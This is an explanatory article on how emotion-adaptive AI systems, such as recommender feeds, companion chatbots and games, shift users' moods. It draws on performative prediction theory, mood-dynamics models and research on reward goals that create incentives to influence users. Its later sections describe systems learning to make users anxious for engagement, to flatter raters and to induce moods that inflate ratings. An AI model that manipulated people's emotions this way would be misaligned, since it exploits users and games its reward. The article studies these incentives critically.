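# How AI systems that adapt to their users' emotions change those emotions

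## What it means for an AI system to adapt to a user's emotions

Many AI systems change what they do in response to signs of how a person feels. A social media feed shows more of whatever kept the user scrolling. A companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, softens its tone when the user describes a bad day. Some video games raise or ease the tension as the player's stress changes. These responses also change the user's feelings, which then affect what the system does next. Where this feedback loop leads is an open question. One worry is that it pushes people toward the emotional states the system is tuned to respond to and holds them there.

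*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) argues for treating emotional harm as its own class of safety problem, including harm from systems that are not designed around emotion but affect it as a by-product of optimising for something else. The paper also distinguishes engagement from how people feel, a distinction that talk of "addictive" technology tends to blur. Engagement is behaviour that a platform counts as use, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. A rise in engagement is not by itself evidence of any emotional change.

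### Affect and its baseline

Psychologists use the word *affect* for how a person feels at a given time, and they usually describe it on two scales. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* runs from calm to excited. Fear is unpleasant and high in arousal, boredom is unpleasant and low, and contentment is pleasant and low. People feel outright anger or joy only now and then, but they always have some level of valence and arousal, so researchers can ask about these at any moment. In a study by Kuppens, Champagne and Tuerlinckx (2012), *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life*, 79 students carried palmtop computers that beeped ten times a day for two weeks. At each beep, the student marked a point on a square grid with valence along one side and arousal along the other. *Conscious experience and emotion* notes, however, that some psychologists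 doubt whether arousal is a fundamental part of affect.

Affect moves around a level that differs from person to person. This is the *emotional baseline*, the level to which a person's mood tends to return when nothing disturbs it. The pull is strong: according to *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, happiness eventually returns to a baseline even after a change as large as winning the lottery. Wirth, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intraindividual variability in affect (MIVA)*, put the idea into an equation:

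A = r / (1 + e^−(a + Ru·Iu + Rp·Ip)) − r/2

A is the person's valence at one moment, on a scale of width r centred on zero. The term a sets the baseline, to which A returns once the effects of past events have faded. Iu and Ip add up the unpleasant and pleasant events so far, and Ru and Rp measure how strongly the person reacts to each kind. Each event's weight in its sum is 1/(1 + D·t), where t is the time since the event and D is how quickly the person gets over things. With D at 0.2, the value Wirth and colleagues chose for their illustration, an event has half its original weight after five units of time and a third after ten.

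The equation states a theory precisely, and Wirth and colleagues tested their method of fitting it on simulated people. In the equation, a pleasant event every evening raises a person's average mood for as long as the events continue, but leaves the baseline, a, unchanged. A long stretch of better (or worse) mood therefore doesn't prove that a baseline has shifted.

### The affective loop

Researchers who build emotion-sensitive software call the cycle between system and user the *affective loop*. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023), a survey of such work in video games, divides the loop into four phases. One of its examples, StartleMart, a game for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, illustrates all four. The game is a form of exposure therapy, so it deliberately causes stress in doses.

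- **Elicit.** The patient walks through a virtual supermarket, a setting that is already mildly stressful for people with the disorder.
- **Sense.** A sensor records the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating.
- **Detect.** Software turns the raw signal into an estimate of how stressed the patient is.
- **Adapt.** The game selects what comes next, such as the sound of war, an awkward social encounter or a flashback, to suit that estimate. The patient's reaction starts the next round.

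Yannakakis and Melhart write that the adaptation phase should generally keep the player's experience within bounds the designer fixed in advance. These bounds give the loop a target from the start.

The loop may not close, because a system may fail to detect the emotional changes it causes. In *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, Argasiński (2026) put 20 volunteers through a virtual bus crash with six scripted events, including an explosion and a victim's miscarriage. Every event made people feel much worse, with valence falling by between 1.1 and 1.7 standard deviations of the individual changes. Yet the volunteers reported no change in arousal, and their skin and heart signals changed only in response to the most startling events. These did not include the miscarriage, which the volunteers said affected them most. A system that relied on such signals would have missed most of the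 emotional changes it caused. The sample was small, the sensors were cheap, and the design could not rule out modest changes in arousal. The result also applies only to bodily signals, whereas a chatbot can use the user's words and a feed can use the user's clicks.

### Feeds, chatbots and products with a target emotion

The loop takes a different form in each of the three kinds of system that people meet in practice.

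A recommender feed can adapt to a user's emotions without labelling them. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its main feed. The accompanying notes describe a model that uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict how likely the user is to engage with each post in each of several ways. The feed then ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. X's engineers removed every hand-written feature, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, so no line of code deals with anger. But if a user replies more when angry, the model will predict a higher chance of a reply to posts that make this user angry, and the feed will rank those posts higher without representing anger as such. Sensing and detecting are therefore a single step, the prediction of what the user will do.

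Some chatbots have a separate component for emotion. The robot in *Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) transcribes the user's speech, looks up the emotional scores of the words in a dictionary of over 20,000 entries, and estimates the user's expression from a camera image. All of this goes into the prompt for a language model, which writes a supportive reply of at most 15 words. Five people tried the robot and on average rated it somewhat above a version without the emotional readings, but a group that small provides very little evidence. An emotion component can also model the chatbot's own mood. The companion chatbot in *ZifaMem* (2026) works out how the user's message would affect the companion and puts the companion's mood into the prompt. General assistants usually have no such component, but a language model that has learned from enormous amounts of human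 writing will still respond differently to a despairing message than to a cheerful one.

In other products, the makers choose the emotion. *VR Calm Plus* (2026) describes a virtual world that changes as the user squeezes a plush toy and that moves in stages from lively images toward relaxation. The zombie game Left 4 Dead, one of Yannakakis and Melhart's examples, follows a preset curve of tension by changing the number and position of the zombies. In *The Virtual Emotion Loop*, Andreoletti, Luceri and colleagues (2021) proposed the purest form of the idea, in which the system keeps altering a virtual scene until the user reaches the emotion that the designer wants. They did not test it on users, and they noted that enough rounds of this might bore people.

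Users of a relaxation product can see which emotion it aims to produce and decide whether to accept that target. Feeds and chatbots don't publish a target emotion, and if they in effect have one, it comes from their training.

### How developers train these systems

**Engagement prediction** is the standard method for feeds. Developers collect records of what the platform showed and what each user did next, then adjust the model until its predicted chances match the records. This step rewards only accuracy. The push toward engagement comes afterwards, when the platform multiplies the predicted chance of each action by a weight and adds the results to score a post. X published its working weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. Counting only those two actions, a post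 with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a copied link scores 0.10. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a copied link scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42, so it ranks higher even though it is a fifth as likely to be liked. The weights have changed over time. In the 2023 code, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a reply was worth 27 reposts and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. The 2026 code also penalizes negative reactions, Antipov notes, so the formula does not reward every strong response.

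The training data keeps changing because users react to a feed that an earlier version of the model arranged. Retraining on this data can settle on a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, which theorists call performative stability.

Instead of matching records, a system using **reinforcement learning** tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. If the reward depends on how the user feels, the system will search for ways to produce that feeling. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) uses such a reward to design racetracks for a driving game. The researchers chose a target curve of arousal over the race and set the reward to minus the area between that curve and the one a track produced, so a perfect match scored zero and anything else scored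 less. For skilled players who tend to lose interest as a race goes on, the program's best tracks for raising arousal agreed with the target 97% of the time on whether arousal was going up or down, compared with 90% for tracks made at random. For steadily lowering the same players' arousal, agreement was only 53%. Some feelings seem much easier to target than others. These tests were simulated, with an automatic driver and a model of arousal based on recordings of earlier players, and nobody has shown that live players would respond as the model predicts.

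After the initial training on text, developers train most chatbots further using **human ratings**. People compare two replies to the same message, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to move the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scores highly.

Emotion can influence users' ratings even when nobody mentions it. Yannakakis and Melhart point out that a like or dislike is already a form of emotional feedback. Mood also affects judgement more generally. Kuppens and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated consumer products, and even their lives as a whole, more favourably when they felt happy. Raters may therefore prefer a reply partly because it cheers them up. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that relief and comfort come at once and show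 up readily in ratings, while any effect on a person's long-term ability to handle emotions is much harder to see there. This argument is about what ratings can capture, and it doesn't establish how far any particular chatbot has come to favour immediate comfort.

Whether a system learns from its users also matters. Pang and colleagues' robot adapts from one sentence to the next, but its language model does not change. Other systems keep learning from user behaviour and reinforce whatever raises engagement. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of the field, found little research on whether such reinforcement makes users more emotionally dependent over time.

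### Four separate claims

"AI systems push people into stable emotional states" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence.

1. The system changes feelings. The user's affect differs from what it would have been without the system.
2. Training rewards the change. The system scores better, on whatever its developers optimise, because the user feels different.
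3. Users converge. People who started in different moods end up in the same state, or in one of a few.
4. The states persist. After a small disturbance, such as a good day at work or a quarrel, user and system return to the same state as long as the user keeps using the system.

An AI system can change a user's feelings without having been rewarded for doing so. For example, a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may feel better after each conversation, even if the developers trained it only for factual accuracy and never used his messages or ratings.

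Developers may train a system on ratings that rise whenever a reply comforts someone, but a grieving man may find no comfort in any reply. The training then rewards a change in his feelings that does not happen. Someone who examines the training goal can find this reward but cannot learn from it how the man feels. Theorists speak of an "influence incentive" when every best policy under a goal changes the user's state of mind.

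Of the four, convergence is the easiest to confuse with a change the system didn't cause. People may well install a companion app when their mood is low. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* describes a theory that evolution favoured people whose mood settles at about 70 to 80 out of 100. If that is roughly right, a thousand lonely new users would drift up to much the same level within some months, and the company's charts would show them converging even if the chatbot had affected none of them.

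Users' emotions can also diverge. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), drawing on accounts from people in intimate relationships with chatbots, proposes that the chatbot intensifies whatever state the user brings. A man who wants to recover from a divorce might grow more confident, while his neighbour, who wants to avoid people, might withdraw further. If both then stayed that way for a year, their emotional changes would have persisted without converging. The users' accounts cannot establish that the chatbot caused such changes, because nobody knows how they would have fared without it.

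If the man feels better every month that he uses the chatbot, the state persists in the sense of the fourth claim, but the equation for mood shows that his baseline may be unchanged. He could find out by going two weeks without his phone.

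## Theory: when a user and an adaptive system settle into one emotional state

Whether users converge, and whether their new emotional states persist, depends on where the feedback between user and system settles. The relevant mathematics developed separately in two fields. Machine learning researchers have studied models that keep learning from people they have already influenced, and psychologists have written equations for how mood changes and returns to a baseline. Together, these results imply that some adaptive systems would hold people in an emotional state, while others would let them return to where they started.

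### Models that learn from data they have changed

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a prediction has no effect on the thing it predicts. This is true of weather forecasts, but some predictions change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. A later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a platform that displays a video prominently because its model predicts that the visitor will like it, which makes a click more likely.

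The framework starts from a *distribution map*, written D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once developers deploy the model with those settings. In this notation, a *performatively stable* model satisfies:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ_PS)

The stable model appears on both sides, so this is a fixed-point condition. Developers who deploy the model, collect fresh data and retrain will get the same model back. A *performatively optimal* model meets a different condition:

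θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ)

Now the data change along with every candidate model, and the winner is the one with the lowest error after its own deployment.

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. The coin can stand for a user who either replies to a post or doesn't (the feed and numbers here are an illustration). Suppose the user would normally reply to 70% of angry posts and 30% of calm ones. The feed gives more room to posts with higher forecast reply rates, so for every 10 points a forecast is above or below 50%, the true rate shifts 2 points from its normal level in the same direction. A model trained on the old data forecasts 70% for angry posts, and the rate rises to 74%. After retraining, the forecast is 74% and the rate is 74.8%. With further retraining, both settle at 75%.

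Yet a model that forecast 83% would have a lower average error, even though the user would reply to only 77% of angry posts. The exaggerated forecast would make the user's behaviour more predictable, which would reduce the error by more than the inaccuracy would add. The average squared error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. In the general formula, where μ is the user's original leaning and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). They are equal only when ε is zero.

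So a stable model need not be the best one, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error. Neither the condition for being stable nor the condition for being best includes the user's wellbeing.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between *learning*, where a model predicts well by fitting people as they currently are, and *steering*, where it does so by moving them to where prediction is easier. In the feed example, each round of retraining involves only learning, yet the user still drifts from 70% to 75%. The user would reach 83% only if developers counted the model's effect on the user as part of its score.

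Developers can easily check stability by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether the error falls. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on how people would behave under every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. So a company whose model fits its users well cannot conclude that they were like this before the model was deployed.

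### When retraining settles, and when it doesn't

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever the sensitivity, ε, is smaller than γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit, and β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data change. The curvature, γ, is the least amount by which the error function curves upward, and a strongly curved function has one clear minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition. In the feed example, the forecast's distance from its stable value falls from 5 points to 1, then to 0.2.

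Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app offers a calming exercise whenever its model puts the chance of distress above 50%, and the user is always calm with the exercise and always distressed without it. The model forecasts distress, the app offers the exercise, and the user is calm. Developers retrain the model on the latest result, so it now forecasts calm, the app drops the exercise, and the distress returns. If they keep retraining this way, the predicted chance of distress alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

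Perdomo and colleagues' example is purely numerical, but such cut-offs are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The students' actual chances jump at that threshold. The paper also cites a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that when predictions strongly affect people, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even if one exists.

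Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by judging the whole series of models a developer deploys. Their *mixture* picks one model from the series at random each time. It is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produces. They proved that any "no-regret" learning method yields such a mixture. A method has no regret if its extra error per round, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks toward zero. They assume nothing about how people respond, so the result holds even when responses change abruptly.

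This result is weaker than it sounds for a theory of emotional states, because the model's forecast can settle while the user's emotions don't. If the developers of the calming app retrain on all past data instead of only the latest, the forecast settles close to 50%. But it keeps moving between exactly 50% and slightly more, so the app keeps switching the exercise off and on, and the user keeps alternating between distress and calm.

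Another obstacle is that a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, found a method that needs far fewer deployments. The number grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 takes roughly three times as many. They also showed that if people respond weakly and gradually, averaging the settings of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. But the number of deployments also grows with the number of settings, and large models have billions. The method also requires a convex error function (one without separate valleys), and the neural networks behind feeds and chatbots generally don't have one.

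The basic framework also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first one they had met, whereas a bad mood on Monday can last into Tuesday. Farina and Perdomo extend their stability result to data that depend on every model deployed so far. This covers moods that carry over, but it still concerns only the models' average error, so the moods themselves may never settle. Stable models can also be inaccurate, and the paper notes that in the worst cases they have the highest error of all.

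### Shifts that a system causes in its own users

The change on the users' side is an example of what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's users or inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. If software learns to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, its inputs have shifted, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the software didn't cause the snow. The term applies whether the change is good or bad, so it also covers the shift caused by a collision alarm that makes drivers brake in time.

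The shift can happen in two ways that look alike in a company's aggregate data. A news site that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which makes its average reader angrier without changing how any individual feels. Or the same readers may stay and begin to respond differently. Only the second is evidence that a system changes how people feel, and researchers can detect it only by following the same individuals, including those who leave.

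### Mood as a pull toward a baseline

Psychologists have their own theory of stability, and it concerns the person. Kuppens, Oravecz and Tuerlinckx (2010), in *Feelings Change*, proposed a model called DynAffect, in which each person has a "home base" of valence and arousal. Their equation for each of these is:

rate of change = attractor strength × (home base − current feeling) + random disturbance

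The home base is the person's emotional baseline. Attractor strength is how strongly their feelings are pulled back toward it, and the disturbance is everything that happens to them. The pull grows with distance from the baseline. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* gives a version of this process in separate steps, each of which closes a fixed fraction of the distance to the baseline and then adds noise.

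Kuppens, Oravecz and Tuerlinckx fitted the model to two sets of diaries, one from 79 students over two weeks and one from 60 students who reported their feelings fifty times a day for four days. They then tried a version without the pull, in which feelings just wander. The fit score, where lower is better, worsened from −3,604 to 20,408 for the longer diaries and from −6,697 to 7,906 for the shorter ones. This is good evidence that some pull exists. However, the model's predicted ranges for a student's last report of valence, which should have contained that report 95% of the time, did so only about 80% of the time.

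Researchers disagree about the exact form of the pull. Wirth and colleagues object that DynAffect can produce moods beyond the ends of the scale, and they cite doubts about its assumption that feelings fade exponentially. The DynAffect researchers accept that baselines can move after major life events and that some people may have more than one. In *The Affective Ising Model*, Loossens, Mestdagh and colleagues (2020) built a nonlinear alternative in which pleasant and unpleasant feelings each reinforce themselves and suppress each other, partly to explain moods that cluster around several levels. If some people have two resting moods without any AI, then finding two clusters among a chatbot's users doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused them.

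*The dynamics of emotions in online interaction* (Garcia, Kappas and colleagues, 2016) measured both the pull back toward an emotional baseline and the push from outside. In two of the studies, 144 people read real forum threads and reported their feelings after each one. On a scale from −1 to 1, valence returned toward a baseline of 0.056 at a rate of 0.367 per minute, so half of any deviation would fade in about two minutes. An emotional thread pushed valence by about 0.14 per minute in its own direction. Under an endless run of negative threads, the average reader's valence would settle where the push equals the pull, at 0.056 − 0.14/0.367, or about −0.33, leaving out some small correction terms. Nobody tested such a run, and the researchers deliberately balanced negative threads with positive ones.

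By contrast, both positive and negative threads raised arousal, and readers felt more inclined to join a discussion once their arousal rose above the midpoint of the scale. A feed that adapts to replies might therefore favour exciting posts without favouring unpleasant ones. However, arousal explained only 14% of the variation in readers' wish to take part.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers. It combines a mood that returns to its baseline with a system that influences that mood.

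Let m be a user's mood, with a baseline of 0. At each step, 30% of any deviation fades, so the return rate r is 0.3. The system has an emotional tone, a, and the user's mood moves 20% of the way from its present level toward that tone, so the susceptibility k is 0.2. The next mood, m′, is:

m′ = 0.7m + 0.2(a − m)

Suppose the system keeps a gloomy tone of −0.8 whatever the user does. A user who starts at the baseline moves to −0.16, then −0.24, then −0.28. Another user, who starts at a cheerful +0.6, moves to 0.14, then −0.09, then about −0.21. Both settle at −0.32, where the system's pull balances the return to baseline. This state is stable even though the system doesn't learn or adapt, and a radio station that played only sad songs could have the same effect on a constant listener.

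Suppose the developers now refit the system by waiting for the mood to settle, measuring it, and setting the tone equal to it. The tone rises from −0.8 to −0.32, and the mood settles at about −0.13. After the next refit, it settles at about −0.05. Under any tone a, the mood settles at ka/(r + k), which is 0.4a here, so each refit multiplies the gap from the baseline by 0.4. This is a simple case of the theorem about retraining. If the developers measure fit by squared error, retraining converges for any sensitivity below 1, and here the sensitivity is 0.4. The only performatively stable tone is 0, the user's own baseline, so refitting alone does not lock the user into a mood away from that baseline.

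That reassuring result depends on how the system acts on the user. In this model, the user's mood moves toward the system's tone and would stop moving if the two matched. If the tone instead added a push of 0.2a at each step, a user with a baseline of −0.1 would end up at −0.3 after repeated refits, three times as far below neutral. The system in the feed example also added a push, which is why retraining moved the user from 70% to 75%.

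A system that amplifies moods can do more. Let it push in the direction of whatever mood it detects:

m′ = 0.7m + 0.2 tanh(gm)

The function tanh roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the push never exceeds 0.2 per step. The gain, g, sets how strongly the system reacts to a slight mood. Close to the baseline, each step multiplies the mood by 0.7 + 0.2g.

At g = 1 the multiplier is 0.9, so moods still fade and 0 is the only stable state, but a bad mood takes six or seven steps to halve, compared with about two without the system. At g = 3 the multiplier is 1.3, and slight moods grow. A user who starts at −0.05 moves to −0.065, then to −0.084, and eventually settles near −0.64. A user who starts at +0.05 rises to about +0.64. The baseline is now unstable, and two stable states have replaced it. This change happens at g = 1.5, where the multiplier reaches 1.

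These states are stable under small disturbances. If a good day lifts the unhappy user's mood from −0.64 to −0.10, it falls back to −0.64. If the day lifts it to +0.10, the same system raises it further, to +0.64.

The exact numbers depend on the form of the equation. If the mood moved toward a tone of tanh(gm), as in the first version of the example, the switch would occur at g = 2.5, and the two stable moods at g = 3 would be about ±0.26. In both versions, someone chose the system's rule by hand. In some simulations, trained agents instead learn a rule and concentrate users in one region.

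If the user stops using the system, only the return to baseline remains, and m′ = 0.7m. A mood of −0.64 roughly halves in two steps, to −0.45 and then −0.31, and after ten steps it is −0.02. Whether a step lasts a minute or a week has to be measured. In Garcia and colleagues' reading studies, about 30% of a deviation in valence faded each minute, but those were passing reactions to forum threads. A low mood after a divorce fades far more slowly.

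### What the example predicts

A fixed tone should make users more alike. A user with baseline b settles at 0.6b + 0.4a, so the differences between users shrink to 60% of their former size. Each user's own ups and downs should also shrink, by about 18% if random events of the same size keep disturbing the mood, because the system also pulls the mood toward a fixed level. To test for both effects, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use the system, since lonely newcomers may drift toward a common level anyway.

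Strong amplification should split users by their starting mood. People who started in almost the same mood would end up far apart, and how they felt in the first days would predict which way each of them went. If half the users settled at +0.64 and half at −0.64, the mean would be 0, and a study that reported only the mean would show no effect. Weaker amplification would not split users, but it would measurably affect how long bad moods last while people are using the system.

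In every version of the theory, users' moods should move back toward their earlier levels after they stop using the system. If this happens, and similar people who keep using it show no such change, that is evidence that the system was maintaining the mood. If a user's mood doesn't change after stopping, the system may never have affected it, or the user's baseline may have shifted. Researchers can tell these apart only if they also know how the person felt before starting.

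### What the example leaves out

The example's most serious omission is lasting change, because it holds the user's baseline mood at 0. If the baseline instead drifted slowly toward the user's recent mood, then under the gloomy tone the falling mood would lower the baseline, and the lower baseline would reduce the mood further, until both reached −0.8. The user's mood would then stay there even after they stopped using the system. Even very slow drift would eventually have this result, so a study lasting a few weeks could find full recovery and still miss the danger to people who use a system for years.

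The return rate, r, could change as well. In the longer of the two DynAffect diary studies, students who tended to brood had a weaker pull back to their usual level of arousal, though the shorter study did not confirm this. If a chatbot encouraged brooding and r fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the user would settle at −0.53 instead of −0.32 in response to the same gloomy tone.

People also get used to a system's tone, which makes them less susceptible to it. If habituation halved the user's susceptibility, the gloomy tone would hold the mood at −0.20. If susceptibility fell to zero, the mood would return to the baseline even with the system still running.

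Other people also affect the user's mood. If the user has a cheerful friend with a tone of +0.5 and as much influence as the system, the user's mood settles at about −0.09. If time with the chatbot then replaces time with the friend, the mood falls back toward −0.32, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Finally, users can quit. Suppose a companion app that strongly amplifies emotions splits its users into a happy group and a miserable one, and most of the miserable ones delete it. In the company's data, users would then appear to have converged on +0.64, because most of the people the app had made feel worse would be missing.

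## Theory: which training goals reward changing how users feel

Retraining a model for accuracy alone can shift a user's mood without rewarding the shift, but some training goals do reward it. If people in a certain mood click more or rate replies more highly, a system can raise its score by putting them in that mood. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model for working out which training goals reward such shifts.

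### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward for each step. The reward rule stays fixed, which amounts to assuming that the user never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

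- **S**, the possible situations outside the user's head, such as which posts are available.
- **Θ**, the user's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state, θ, is everything in a person that affects how they rate the system's actions at that moment, and the definition expressly includes emotions along with beliefs and preferences. (In the previous section, θ stood for a model's settings.)
- **A**, the actions open to the system.
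- **T**, the rule that gives the chances of each next situation and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
- **R**, a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. R(x; θ) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to step x, where a step is a situation, an action and the situation that follows.

Because R depends on θ, a person can rate the same action differently when calm and when anxious. A calm person can also rate something that would happen only when they were anxious. For example, they might ask a friend in advance not to let them read the news during a panic.

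In one of the paper's examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates doing nothing at 10 points and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would rate doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. His current self and the conspiracy theorist he could become disagree completely about which *policy* (the system's rule for choosing actions) is best. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach.

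They then tell a second story with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energized she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The model can therefore show that a goal rewards changing someone's emotions, but not whether the change is bad. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which discusses the model, holds that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

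Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing a user if the user's cognitive states unfold with different probabilities than they would under an *inaction policy*, in which the system does nothing at every step. By this definition, a chatbot that keeps a grieving man sad when he would otherwise have recovered has influenced him, even though his mood hasn't changed.

A goal creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that goal influences the user. The system does not have to intend this influence. For example, a system rewarded only for acting at random would have an influence incentive if random actions happened to upset people.

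Inaction is hard to define for a feed because a feed has to show something. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Four goals applied to one feed

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whose rating counts. In each session, a feed shows either ordinary posts, which here count as inaction, or alarming ones. A calm user gives ordinary posts 1 point of engagement and alarming posts −2, because a calm user hides alarming posts and leaves early. An anxious user gives ordinary posts 0 points and alarming posts 3. Ordinary posts leave the user calm at the start of the next session, and alarming posts leave them anxious.

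The table gives the best policy's effect over three sessions under each of four training goals. H is the number of sessions, θ_0 is the user's cognitive state at the start, θ_t is the state at the start of session t, and θ_H is the state after the last session. Σ means the sum over all sessions.

| Goal | What the system maximises | A user who starts calm | A user who starts anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
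| Real-time reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_t) | becomes anxious | stays anxious |
| Final reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_H) | becomes anxious | stays anxious |
| Initial reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_0) | stays calm | stays anxious |
| Myopic reward | R(x_t; θ_t), one session at a time | stays calm | stays anxious |

*Real-time reward* scores each session according to the user's state during that session. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this goal, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Leaving the calm user alone for H sessions earns H points. Making them anxious earns −2 in the first session and 3 in each later one, for a total of −2 + 3(H − 1). Making the user anxious therefore earns less than leaving them alone over two sessions (1 point against 2), but more over three (4 against 3) or any larger number.

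This goal could be defended as maximising how good each moment is for the person living through it, but Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up the scores assumes that ratings from different cognitive states are comparable. In their example, a person in an ordinary state gives inaction 5 points and a certain action 0. The action puts the person in a state where inaction gets 25 and the action 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. Yet over three steps inaction earns 15, while taking the action twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Emotions could easily produce this pattern, since good moods tend to raise people's ratings. A system could then gain by using actions that people dislike in any mood to put them in a mood where they overrate everything.

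*Final reward* scores everything according to the user's state at the end. A chatbot trained on a thumbs-up for the whole conversation has roughly this goal. So does standard training on human ratings, if each word counts as a step, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. In the feed example, influencing the user raises the score even within a single session, because the user, now anxious, looks back and gives alarming posts 3 points and ordinary posts 1. The user's earlier objection doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery by chatbots results from this kind of goal. However, the people who rate replies for a developer are often not the chatbot's users, in which case the direct incentive is to sway the raters.

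*Initial reward* scores everything according to the user's state at the start. This is roughly the goal of a developer who first learns what a user wants and then trains a chatbot to provide it over long simulated conversations. This goal can keep users from changing, though it might seem only to remove any reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may repeat his earlier preference.

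The same goal can also move people away from their initial state. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates his situation at −1. A system that serves his original wish must get him to aim for three, which it does by making him more anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two units, as he first wanted, but rates his situation at −5, whereas a system trained on real-time reward would not have made him more anxious.

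*Myopic reward* counts only the next step. Most feeds in use rank posts this way, by each post's predicted engagement. Standard training on human ratings also fits here if a step is a whole reply, so it falls under two goals. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching practices to goals in this way relies on simplifying assumptions. In the feed example, a myopic system never makes a calm user anxious, because doing so would immediately lose points. But it keeps an anxious user anxious, because alarming posts earn 3 points now and ordinary ones earn nothing.

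Under the first two goals, users end up anxious whatever mood they start in. Under the other two, calm users stay calm and anxious users stay anxious. Anxious users therefore stay anxious under all four goals, but that depends on the invented numbers. If anxious people gave ordinary posts 4 points instead of 0, a myopic feed would calm them. Carroll and colleagues also examine goals that use how the user would have changed alone as a baseline, goals that forbid influence, and goals that allow only influence the user would welcome in every cognitive state. They find that these goals either still permit unwanted influence or leave the system with very little it may do.

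### How far ahead the system plans

A system's *planning horizon* is the number of steps the system takes into account. Researchers had disagreed about whether a short horizon makes a system safer, and Carroll and colleagues traced the disagreement to three separate effects.

First, a longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Training that counts rewards from only the next five conversations can't produce a strategy that takes ten conversations to work.

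A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up any reward it loses by influencing the user. The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a user with two possible cognitive states, in a world with finitely many situations where each action has a deterministic result and the change from the first state to the second can't be undone. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then under real-time reward and a long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the change, because the gain recurs and any loss from making the change happens only once. In the feed example, alarming the user earns 3 points less than leaving them calm in the first session, and 2 points more in each later one. Even if the first session scored −200 instead of −2, alarming the user would give a higher total reward from the 102nd session on. The same argument would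 apply to making people content if contented people clicked more.

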